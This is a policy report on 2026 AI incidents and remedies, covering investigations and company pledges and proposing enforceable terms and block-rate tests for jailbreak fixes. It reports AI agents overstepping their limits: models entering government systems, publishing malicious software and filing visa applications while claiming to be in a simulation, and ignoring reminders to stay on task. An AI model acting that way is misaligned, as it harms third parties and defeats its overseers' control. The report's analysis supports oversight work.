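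The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's assessment of 9 September reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But even a search of this size didn't find everything the public would want to know about. Later that month, Anthropic discovered the visa applications, some of which its model had filed in May. Anthropic may have considered them less serious than a break-in, or the search may not have included those runs.

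Anthropic went further than OpenAI in experimenting on the models themselves. Its researchers read the models' reasoning, asked them questions partway through a run, examined their internal activity and reran edited transcripts. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the internet while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

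Stronger evidence that the target was a real system didn't significantly change what Mythos 5 did, although it mostly backed down when told unambiguously that the target was real. When researchers reminded it to stay within its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns. When three turns had passed since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. A rule that appears only once, at the start of a long test, may therefore have little effect.

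These results led Anthropic to correct its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The correction is a good reason to distrust any early account of an agent's motives that relies only on what the agent wrote. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, and it hasn't studied the January incident in the same depth.

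### Who should investigate

| | Company's own staff | Invited outsiders | Independent official body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything the company has kept | Whatever the company agrees to share | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| Independence | Low, since staff are judging their employer | Moderate, since the company chooses them and helps set the scope | High, if its budget and staff don't depend on the industry |
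| Speed | Days for the basic facts, weeks for causes | Four weeks from agreement to report in METR's case | In aviation, about a month for the first facts and one to two years for a final report |
| Publication | The company decides | The contract decides | The law can require it |

Only the company's own staff can act fast enough to stop an attack and save the evidence, so they have to start the investigation. But they are the least able to judge decisions made by their colleagues or managers, and METR was not allowed to examine those decisions.

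The value of invited outside reviewers depends heavily on their contract. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except for the general scope and terms. METR's private report contained over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but METR could publish only 30. METR says it disclosed in the report anything important that OpenAI removed. Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing.

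The terms have improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR staff were getting access similar to that of employees. The company gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other developers should adopt these terms before they have an incident, because a company in a scandal has more reason to bargain for secrecy.

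Even under good terms, outside investigators depend on developers to invite them. METR's team acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The team stands by its conclusions, and its openness about this concern makes them more credible. But an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to weigh it.

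### The transportation safety board as a model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It is separate from the agencies that regulate transport, and it can demand records and testimony. It publishes a probable cause and safety recommendations, but can't fine anyone or order a repair. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. This makes it easier for engineers and pilots to speak openly, but regulators and prosecutors can still build their own cases against them.

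Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to help the NTSB establish the facts, but the board excludes their lawyers and writes the analysis itself. This arrangement would suit AI well, since hardly anyone outside a developer understands its training systems. Under it, OpenAI's engineers would have explained the logs, and an official would have decided which logs and dates to examine.

An AI version of an air-accident investigator would first need a law that specifies when it should investigate and requires developers to notify it, because a break-in by an AI agent is much easier to hide than a plane crash.

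It would also need rules on record-keeping. Airliners have to carry flight recorders, but evidence can still be lost. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and the crew's conversation was overwritten before anyone saved it. Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours. Boeing also couldn't find paperwork showing who had removed the panel at the factory. For AI, the equivalent would be minimum retention periods for agents' logs and a duty to save the model, the test set-up and records of staff decisions.

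The investigators would need secure computers to rerun a dangerous model and enough money to analyse millions of pages of transcripts. They would also have to work faster than the NTSB, because developers may replace a model several times during a two-year investigation. The body should publish its first findings within about a month and issue urgent recommendations as soon as it has evidence for them. It could publish causes promptly while withholding technical details until the affected companies have fixed the weaknesses.

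The NTSB's lack of enforcement power would be a bigger problem for an AI investigator. In aviation, a regulator can turn the NTSB's recommendations into binding rules, and the Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. No US federal agency has comparable authority over frontier models. Until one does, an AI investigator should at least be able to require a developer to state in writing which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the rest.

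## What AI companies have pledged after safety failures

When a frontier model fails, the developer usually writes its own remedy, under whatever pressure a government can apply. Three sets of promises from 2026 are public in enough detail to compare. OpenAI made the first in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company had banned the perpetrator's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Anthropic published the second on 30 June, as the US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI published the third on 28 September, after its agents entered Australian government websites.

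### How Anthropic and the US government reached terms

US officials wanted Anthropic to close the bypass that Amazon had found. They had more leverage than the Australian or Canadian government because their export controls had already led Anthropic to withdraw both models. The company lost revenue from its best product every day the talks continued, and only the US government could lift the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic was planning to go public, so the threat of another shutdown would still matter after the models returned.

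Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In it, he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks, as Mills reports, and wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". "Releases" is the hardest of these terms to interpret. It could mean only that Anthropic will show officials its models early, which the company announced four days later. It could also mean that Anthropic will listen to officials about when to release a model, or even wait for their consent. In its own text, Anthropic promises access and testing but gives nobody the right to delay a release.

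Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that it was unclear what the government had required of Anthropic. A person familiar with the talks said the two sides were also working on a policy framework for similar future situations. If they put fuller terms in writing, they haven't published them. Outsiders have only a company blog post and a few phrases from the government's letter, and can't tell whether either is complete.

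### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic finished its technical fix before announcing its other promises. When the new classifier flags a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable.

Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99 per cent of the time, but its announcement does not give the old safeguards' block rate. If that rate was 95 per cent, the new classifier cut successful attempts by a factor of at least five. If it was zero, the factor is at least 100. The announcement also omits the number of attempts and the block rate for variations on the technique, which an attacker would probably try next.

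The fallback model, Opus 4.8, reduces the practical effect of the fix. It was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests, so a user whose request is blocked may get similar help from it unless its own safeguards also block the request. The design is reasonable if the real danger is what Fable could do with the same technique on a harder target. But the fix probably did more to widen Fable's safety margin and reassure officials than to prevent anyone from obtaining this particular attack.

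Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and reached a favourable verdict, but did not publish the results or the standard that the classifier had to meet. Officials had rejected the company's earlier changes, so they must have had some idea of what would be enough. Knowing that standard would help other developers, who could face the same demand.

Programmers bear much of the burden, because the classifier flags more of their harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't give a rate. If the increase were half a percentage point, a coding agent that sent 1,000 requests a day would have five more of them diverted to the older model. That might be a minor annoyance, or it might spoil a long task if the older model made a mistake at an important step.

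Anthropic promised to keep refining its cyber classifier. It has since refined Fable's separate biology classifier by rewriting the rules that define which requests to block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier. The biology classifier now allows more harmless work while generally still blocking dangerous requests. The same method could help programmers, but the biology results don't show how often the cyber classifier blocks their harmless work.

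### Anthropic's four lasting commitments

Anthropic's other promises concern its future relations with the government. The company says they combine existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with US government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much each promise adds.

The commitment on early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Government partners will be able to evaluate these models and test their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff. The text doesn't specify who decides which models qualify. Early testing is worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the June dispute. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Amazon still found a bypass within days.

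Anthropic also promised that when it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and hand over any new safeguards for independent testing. It pledged to send officials its threat intelligence reports before publishing them and to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created under the June executive order. Anthropic will presumably decide what counts as "significant", which weakens the promise to notify. The company considered Amazon's finding minor, so it could have kept this promise in June without telling the government about the finding.

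For joint research, Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities, share its expertise in testing models, and provide "a significant compute allocation". CAISI is small, so the extra computing power could greatly increase how much it can test, but it could also make CAISI dependent on a company whose models it has to judge. The text specifies no amount and does not guarantee that the support would continue after an unfavourable evaluation.

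Anthropic's last commitment is to help develop a "shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard" for frontier developers and to contribute tests and tools to it. The company also wants governments to turn such rules into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such regulation would benefit the public if the standard were good, and it would benefit Anthropic because competitors would have to pay for similar precautions.

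None of the four commitments has a deadline, a numerical target or a named body to check compliance, and Anthropic's text sets no penalty for breaking them. The Commerce Department could respond to a breach with another export-control letter, but nothing public makes lifting the controls conditional on these commitments. A letter would also be a disproportionate response to a minor breach such as a late threat report.

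### OpenAI's pledges to Australia

Australia's government had less immediate leverage over OpenAI. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the government wanted to pursue criminal charges if possible, but hadn't established who was legally responsible for the Medicare breach. It had started a rapid review, and mandatory reporting was likely to follow. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was due to face questions from a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had publicly criticised OpenAI's delay, but no published document lists what his government asked the company to promise.

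In the government's review, PM&C recommended encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" with them. A company with local staff and facilities has more to lose in a dispute, but a government that has worked hard to attract them may hesitate to drive them away.

OpenAI's most useful pledge is to notify any other affected agencies it finds "promptly and directly with the information available" and send them updates, according to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026). Previously, the company's practice was to complete its investigation before notifying agencies. The pledge doesn't define "promptly" in hours or days, or set criteria for which agencies count as "affected". OpenAI could again decide, as it did for the Institute of Health and Welfare, that an incident falls below its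 disclosure threshold. The pledge also covers only agencies, so a private Australian hospital would have to rely on OpenAI's general practice of notifying organisations.

Gibson reports that OpenAI said it had added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring and introduced controls that can block live internet access. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Kwon told the committee new monitoring lets staff step in immediately and stop training if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't.

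Blocking access is a stronger measure than faster alerts, because it doesn't depend on anyone making the right decision in time. Faster alerts wouldn't have helped on 27 June, when on-call staff knew of an alert and still advised that a hacking test could continue. When committee members asked whether an OpenAI model could breach water, gas or oil facilities, Kwon said the company didn't know because it would depend on each facility's security. That uncertainty is a reason to want a measurable promise about containment. OpenAI could, for example, publish how many test runs have live internet access and how many unauthorised connections its controls block.

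OpenAI also promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts. Before the end of the year, it is due to propose better rules for reporting such incidents and ways to protect government systems, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). It will also advise on how governments should handle incidents like OpenAI's own. The recommendations will "inform" OpenAI's approach, so the company can reject them, and the taskforce has no announced role in checking whether OpenAI keeps its other promises. Outside experts can give this advice honestly, but OpenAI is a poor choice to convene them because it will have to follow the new rules.

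The financial pledge consists of credits from a $1 billion fund for organisations that defend essential services. OpenAI announced the fund in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* on 3 September, a week before it told Services Australia about the breach, and did not create it to make amends. The fund is global, and Australia's share is unspecified. It pays for subsidised access to OpenAI's own cyber models, training and technical support, so a credit costs the company less than its face value and an agency can't spend it on other suppliers. The government has begun moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. OpenAI promised staff to help agencies understand the incident and assess its impact, but the published accounts mention no money for the agencies' own costs.

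### OpenAI's letter to Canadian ministers

The Tumbler Ridge case concerns a decision by people at OpenAI more than a flaw in a model. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's software flagged the perpetrator's account in June 2025. Human reviewers banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for contacting the police. After the shooting, when the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account and shared it with the police.

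Canadian politicians had summoned the company's leaders to explain. The government regarded the failure to report the account as a serious lapse and threatened to regulate AI chatbots unless their developers could show proper safeguards, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI met four ministers, Solomon among them, on Tuesday 24 February and sent its letter two days later. It made four commitments:

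- OpenAI will work with the government and experts to improve its criteria for referring users to the police, and will be transparent about its referrals.
- It will set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT will direct users in distress to help in their own country or region, such as a local helpline.
- OpenAI will get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and will periodically review the thresholds that its software uses to flag potential violence.

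OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria by the time of the letter, and some months earlier had begun consulting specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user who poses an imminent risk even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. This shows that the old rule failed in this case even if staff followed it correctly, but not that a referral would have prevented the shooting.

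Looser criteria, like a stricter classifier, can also produce more false alarms. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If it had 500 million and OpenAI mistakenly referred one in a million to the police each year, the police would receive 500 false reports annually. Each could lead officers to visit someone who was writing a crime novel or describing a bad day. The promised transparency could show whether OpenAI has struck a good balance, but the letter doesn't specify what figures the company will publish, or when. A useful report would include how many users OpenAI referred, how quickly, and how many of those referrals the police considered worth pursuing.

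O'Leary called the commitments "immediate" but set no dates. Nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for checking them, and the letter sets no penalty for breaking them. She described them as "only the first step" and proposed working with the government on best practices for referrals, including for young users, so the two sides may have agreed on firmer terms since then. Engadget found it unclear whether OpenAI would make the same changes in other countries.

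### The clauses compared

| Clause | Anthropic and the United States | OpenAI and Australia | OpenAI and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of facts | Timeline and test results, which support Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor | Account of what agents did at each of four agencies, with findings still provisional | Short account of both ChatGPT accounts and the decision not to call the police |
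| Apology or admission | None | Apology for the access and for the response | No apology; concedes that OpenAI would refer the account today |
| Technical fix | New classifier with a reported block rate | Network restrictions and monitoring, with no figures | Better detection of banned users who return, with no figures |
| Outside testing | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and can test future ones | None promised | None promised |
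| Future notification | Tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks and misuse | Tell further affected agencies "promptly and directly" | Tell police about credible and imminent threats |
| Access for officials | Early access to some models and their safeguards | Briefings and testimony, but no promised access to models or logs | Direct contact for police, but no promised access to OpenAI's systems |
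| Money or staff | Research teams and computing power, with no amounts | Support staff, and credits from an existing fund | No new amount or staffing level |
| Deadline | None for the four lasting commitments | Taskforce proposals by the end of 2026; none for notice | None |
| Outside monitoring of compliance | None | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

In all three texts, the company explains what happened, describes a technical change and promises to notify someone in future. Companies can offer these fairly easily because they have to explain the failure to their customers anyway, and they choose the fix and decide what words like "significant" and "promptly" mean. An account of the facts is still valuable, even though the company decides what to include. For example, Australian agencies could compare OpenAI's account with their own logs.

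Only OpenAI's text for Australia contains an apology. Anthropic denied wrongdoing, so it had little reason to apologize. When it withdrew the models on 12 June, it wrote that it was complying with the order but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak justified a recall. In its letter to Canada, OpenAI expresses sympathy without accepting blame, which lawyers often advise after a death because bereaved families may sue. The lack of an apology is therefore a poor guide to how seriously a company will treat the repair, and Anthropic's fix is the best documented of the three.

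Only Anthropic's case includes outside testing, and only the Australian case sets a deadline for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered resources, but neither stated an amount for the country concerned. None of the texts includes an outside compliance monitor or a consequence for breaking a promise. CAISI's tests come closest to outside monitoring, but they cover Anthropic's models and safeguards, so they wouldn't reveal a failure by the company to report a jailbreak.

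The one government that had forced a product off the market got a fix with a numerical measure and an outside test. Its leverage may not explain that stronger remedy, because the failure was also the easiest to measure. Amazon had supplied a particular technique, and engineers could run it again and count how often it worked. OpenAI's failures, which involved agents that pursued harmless questions by unauthorised means and reviewers who followed a rule that was too narrow, have no such obvious test.

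Three cases can't establish a settled norm. Two come from the same company, the failures were of different kinds, and all three drew enough political attention to produce a public document. When an AI agent enters a small company's server, the developer may promise more in a private settlement, or nothing at all. The table is a reasonable checklist for the next negotiation, but a government that wants a particular clause can't argue that every responsible developer already accepts it.

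### Negotiated agreements and unilateral pledges

A company that makes a unilateral pledge writes the terms itself and can usually reword or withdraw them without anyone else's consent. In a negotiated agreement, each side gives something up and can object if the other changes the terms. If officials gave something in return for a company's promise, they have a strong political claim to see the promise kept and may be able to take back what they gave.

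Anthropic's case comes closest to a negotiated agreement, because Lutnick lifted the controls only after two weeks of talks and a change to the safeguards. But Anthropic alone wrote the published commitments, and it described them as proposals it would scale up as the severity framework developed. The classifier was clearly part of the bargain. The promises of computing power and research teams may have been part of it too, or Anthropic may have added them to improve relations. Lutnick's reference to commitments on "releases" suggests at least some of the wider promises came up in the talks.

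The Canadian letter falls in between. OpenAI wrote it after a meeting with ministers, and O'Leary says the commitment to direct police contacts came at their request. She doesn't say the same of the other three commitments, though the ministers had pressed for concrete action in general. No minister signed the letter, and it records no promise by Canada to hold off on regulation, so the government could accept everything OpenAI offered and still legislate.

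OpenAI's pledges to Australia are unilateral. Albanese welcomed the company's "constructive and open" engagement, but his government conceded nothing in return. It continued its review and then announced plans for a regulator and a reporting law. This was sensible because, although an apology and a taskforce are worth having, accepting them instead of legislation would have left the next developer free to promise less.

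### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic has delivered the parts of its remedy visible to users. It has put Fable 5 back on sale with the new classifier, and has made the draft severity scale and the reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks public. The Frontier Model Forum's similar scale is progress towards the common standard, though other companies also deserve credit for it.

There is much less public evidence on early access, information sharing and joint research. Much of this work would be confidential even if it were going well, since a public list of unfixed jailbreaks would help attackers. Anthropic could still publish summary figures, such as how many jailbreaks it had reported to the government in the past six months, the median time from confirmation to notice, and how much computing power CAISI had received. Its report to the State Department about the visa applications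 in October isn't good evidence either way, because a model caused that incident on its own and the June commitment covers jailbreaks and misuse.

OpenAI kept its promise to send Kwon to the hearing, where he apologised again. It also continued to find and report affected websites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that by 10 October the company had given notice of a sixth Australian government site, up from the four it had named in September. This is evidence that OpenAI is acting on its pledge to give notice. Australian officials would need to know when OpenAI first identified each site to judge whether the notice was prompt.

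The technical changes are harder to assess. OpenAI reports that it has made them, but no outside tester has published a check of them. A period without new incidents would be weak evidence that they work, because the Medicare breach went unnoticed for so long.

For Canada, the letter records that OpenAI has loosened its referral criteria and handed over the second account. Police forces can best judge the other pledges, because they know whether they have a direct contact at OpenAI and whether the referrals they receive are useful.

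OpenAI's promised taskforce for Australia is the next pledge that outsiders can check. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have announced the taskforce's members or recommendations, with less than four weeks left in the year. The government accepted a recommendation from its own review to engage with the taskforce, so officials have a reason to ask about its progress. OpenAI faces no penalty if the proposals are late, but the government can draft its 2027 legislation without them.

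## Writing a remediation agreement that can be enforced

Anthropic and OpenAI could break any of the pledges they published in 2026 with no stated penalty. Binding settlements in other industries usually start from a legal threat, such as a fine, a criminal charge or a shutdown. The authority suspends or drops the threat in return for specified duties, and it can go to court or renew the threat if the company doesn't perform them.

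### Four settlements

In October 2023 a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then moved off again, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. The next day Cruise gave a video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. But it left the dragging out of both the written report due within one day and the update due on the tenth day. It first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

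NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 settled the matter. It required Cruise to pay $1.5 million, submit a plan for better crash reporting within 60 days, and report every 90 days on where its cars drove, what software had changed, which traffic laws the cars had broken and how it measured safety. Cruise also agreed that if NHTSA sued over a breach, it would argue only that it had paid the penalty or had substantially complied. The order was a small part of the crash's consequences for Cruise. Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA* that the company suspended driverless operations nationwide, lost its California licence and recalled all 950 of its cars.

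The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, uses much longer orders. One followed a breach in which a hacker got the personal data of 10.1 million students from Illuminate Education, a school software company. National Law Review's *When "We Take Security Seriously" Isn't Enough* reports the FTC's allegation that a vendor had warned Illuminate of security holes almost two years earlier. Under the final order, outside assessors must review the company's security at the start and then every two years for 10 years, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Illuminate's security chief must also certify compliance every year, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*.

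The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a quicker instrument, the confirmatory action letter. A plant's operator lists in writing what it will do before restarting a reactor, and the NRC confirms that the reactor will stay off until the agency has checked the work. In January 2012 a tube leaked at the San Onofre plant in California, and eight tubes in the same steam generator failed pressure tests. The operator, Southern California Edison, sent its commitments on 23 March, and the NRC issued its *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) four days later. Edison had to find the cause, plug worn tubes, propose inspections or operating limits, and explain in writing why each reactor would be safe.

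The largest of the four settlements is the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the government because two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software on the 737 Max. Two of the jets crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted the facts in January 2021, and prosecutors promised to drop the charge if it complied with the agreement for three years. The $2.51 billion settlement included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, some of which Boeing had already paid, and $500 million for the victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was a fine equal to Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding simulator training for pilots.

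| | Cruise | Illuminate | San Onofre | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | NHTSA | FTC | NRC | Justice Department |
| Main duties | Better crash reports; safety data every 90 days | Security programme, outside assessments, deletion of unneeded data | Find the cause, repair, and justify restarting | Anti-fraud programme; reports at least every three months |
| Duration | Two years, plus up to one | 10 years | Until the NRC gives written permission | Three years, plus up to one |
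| Money | $1.5 million | No fine | No fine | $2.51 billion |
| If the company breaks the terms | Federal lawsuit | Civil penalties for each violation | Formal order | Prosecution |
| Result | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 | Too early to judge | Neither reactor restarted | Breach found in 2024; charge dismissed in 2025 |

Each authority could rely on an existing law, licence or charge. US officials have fewer of these to use against AI developers, so an AI agreement has to state what makes it enforceable. The agreement could be a condition for lifting an export control, the settlement of a state lawsuit over a developer's breach of its safety framework, or a clause in a hosting contract.

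### Boeing's breach and what followed

A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max on 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term of Boeing's agreement with prosecutors ended. Investigators then found lax controls in Boeing's factories, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). The agreement gave prosecutors six months after the term to look for breaches, and they declared one on 14 May. Without that provision, Boeing could have argued that the accident happened too late to be considered.

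In the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors concluded that Boeing had never properly extended its anti-fraud programme to its factories. Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 had found that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft, but executives put keeping planes moving through the factory first. The company also received hundreds of reports that workers were misusing the stamps that certify finished work. Records at one plant wrongly showed that workers had completed every required step.

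These problems had nothing to do with the two pilots or the software. Prosecutors could act on them because Boeing had promised a programme to prevent fraud "throughout its operations" and the agreement let prosecutors alone decide whether the company had broken that promise. A duty limited to pilot training would have been easier to check but would not have covered the factories.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused the deal in December 2024. In his *Order*, he objected to a requirement to consider race when hiring the monitor, and he later wrote that he had also refused partly because Boeing could veto the government's choice. In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case without a guilty plea or a monitor. Boeing agreed to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5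 million more for the families, to spend at least $455 million on its compliance, quality and safety programmes, and to hire a compliance consultant.

Judge O'Connor approved the dismissal of the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 because the law gave him almost no power to refuse it. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Prosecutors had argued that Boeing couldn't fix its culture alone, but they were now relying on a consultant that Boeing would pick. Families of the victims appealed and lost in March 2026. The appeals court refused to reconsider in May, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

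Breaking the agreement was therefore expensive for Boeing, but it didn't lead to a conviction or to closer supervision than prosecutors had proposed in 2024. If only one authority can declare a breach, it can usually forgive the breach too. An AI agreement could reduce this risk by specifying the first consequence of a breach in advance, such as automatically reinstating a limit on the model.

### Scope and interim limits

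A developer and an authority can sign an agreement even if they disagree about how serious a flaw is, as Anthropic and US officials disagreed over Fable 5. Boeing admitted every element of the charge, but Cruise's order records only what NHTSA "asserted" about the incomplete reports. Leaving out an admission is faster, and it suits a disputed jailbreak if the parties agree on what they measured. An admission is more useful if the authority expects to go to court later, because the company can't then dispute the facts.

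The scope clause also has to define the flaw. A workable definition covers the reported technique, its variants and a specified harmful result, such as working attack code. Naming only the reported prompt would be too narrow, since an attacker can reword it, while "dangerous cyber misuse" is too broad to test. The clause should cover every platform that sells the model and any older model that answers when a filter blocks a request. Otherwise the developer could pass the test while users got the same attack code from the older model.

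Interim limits restrict what the model may do until the fix is ready. San Onofre's reactors stayed off, but Edison later proposed running one at reduced power for five months and then inspecting it again (NRC, 2012). Similarly, a developer could keep selling a model but block cybersecurity work or restrict that work to verified users. A full suspension makes sense if the developer can't separate the dangerous ability from the model's other abilities. Any interim limit should expire after a few weeks unless the authority renews it with written reasons, so that officials can't keep a product off the market by doing nothing.

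### Putting a number on the fix

A promise to "strengthen safeguards" is nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can show that the developer broke it. In 2018 an appeals court struck down the FTC's data security order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC rewrote its standard terms the next year, according to *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* lists more specific duties among the changes.

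For a jailbreak, the parties can specify a block rate and how confident the tester must be in it. Suppose they choose 99 per cent blocked and 95 per cent confidence. If a filter let through exactly one attempt in a hundred, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the tester needs 299 attempts with no failures.

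A test that permits no failures can reject a developer's good fix. A filter that really blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts would still fail the test about one time in four. A longer test that allows one or two failures rejects weak filters just as reliably and passes strong ones much more often.

| Failures allowed | Independent attempts needed | Chance that a 99% filter passes | Chance that a 99.9% filter passes |
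|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | Just under 5% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | Just under 5% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | Just under 5% | 97% |

The clause also has to limit retesting. A filter that blocks exactly 99 per cent passes about one test in 20, but if the developer can take the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 40 per cent. Each retest should follow a real change to the safeguards and use new prompts, and the tester should publish how many tests the developer took.

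A 99 per cent block rate may also be too low, since it leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through. At 99.9 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but demonstrating that rate requires blocking 2,995 test attempts in a row. Testing on that scale is affordable if software can run and score the attempts, but expensive if experts have to examine each answer. The parties should choose the rate according to how much damage one successful attempt could do and how quickly the developer would ban an account that kept trying.

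All these figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. If a filter always treats the same prompt the same way, running one prompt 299 times provides only one result. Suppose a tester writes 30 prompts, runs each ten times and sees no failures. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the usual formula for grouped samples divides the 300 attempts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, making them equivalent to about 54 independent attempts. The tester can then claim only that the filter blocks roughly 95 per cent of attempts, well short of 99 per cent.

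Attackers' attempts aren't independent either. The 63 per cent figure can be too high if an attacker keeps repeating a prompt that the filter always blocks, but far too low if a skilled attacker learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt.

Testers therefore have to include variants, such as rewordings, other languages and longer tasks, and most of these should be new to the developer. A developer that knew the test prompts could train its filter to recognise them without fixing the underlying weakness. The tester should also report results for each type of variant separately. If a filter blocks everything except prompts in one language, and those make up 1 per cent of the test, it scores 99 per cent overall even though anyone can bypass it by using that language.

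A filter that blocks every request would pass any test that measures only how many harmful requests it blocks, so the clause also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the filter wrongly blocks. If the filter blocks no more than 12 of 1,000 representative harmless requests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent. This limit protects customers and helps keep the fix in place, because a developer that loses customers to an overcautious filter will want to loosen it once officials stop checking.

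### Testers, reports and records

The company usually pays for outside testing. This is fair, because the company caused the expense and the authority may have no budget for it. But a tester who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient.

An AI remediation agreement should require the developer to propose three candidates for tester and let the authority choose one. Boeing's 2021 agreement used this rule to select the administrator of the families' compensation. The 2025 agreement gives prosecutors less control over the choice of compliance consultant, because Boeing proposes one person and prosecutors may consider only that person's qualifications and written assurances of independence. The developer should pay the tester's fee into an account that the authority controls. Boeing may not hire its consultant for two years after the term, and an AI tester should accept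 a similar ban.

The consultant's role also has useful features. Boeing can reject a recommendation but must give prosecutors its reasons. The consultant must report suspected crimes directly to prosecutors and tell them if Boeing withholds necessary information without good cause.

Cruise had to report every 90 days, and NHTSA could shorten this to 60. A developer can change a filter many times in 90 days, so monthly reports would suit AI better, and the developer would also give notice within a day if a new bypass appears. Reports are more reliable when a named executive signs them. Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer have to certify that the company has disclosed any evidence of fraud against regulators or customers, and they could be prosecuted if they knowingly certify this falsely.

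The authority also needs access to the records behind the reports. For a jailbreak, these include the model version, the filter's settings, test results and logs of similar attempts by real users. Boeing's 2021 agreement let it withhold documents for legal reasons, but required it to list what it withheld and justify each refusal. A developer could do the same for trade secrets and customers' data, and let the tester examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

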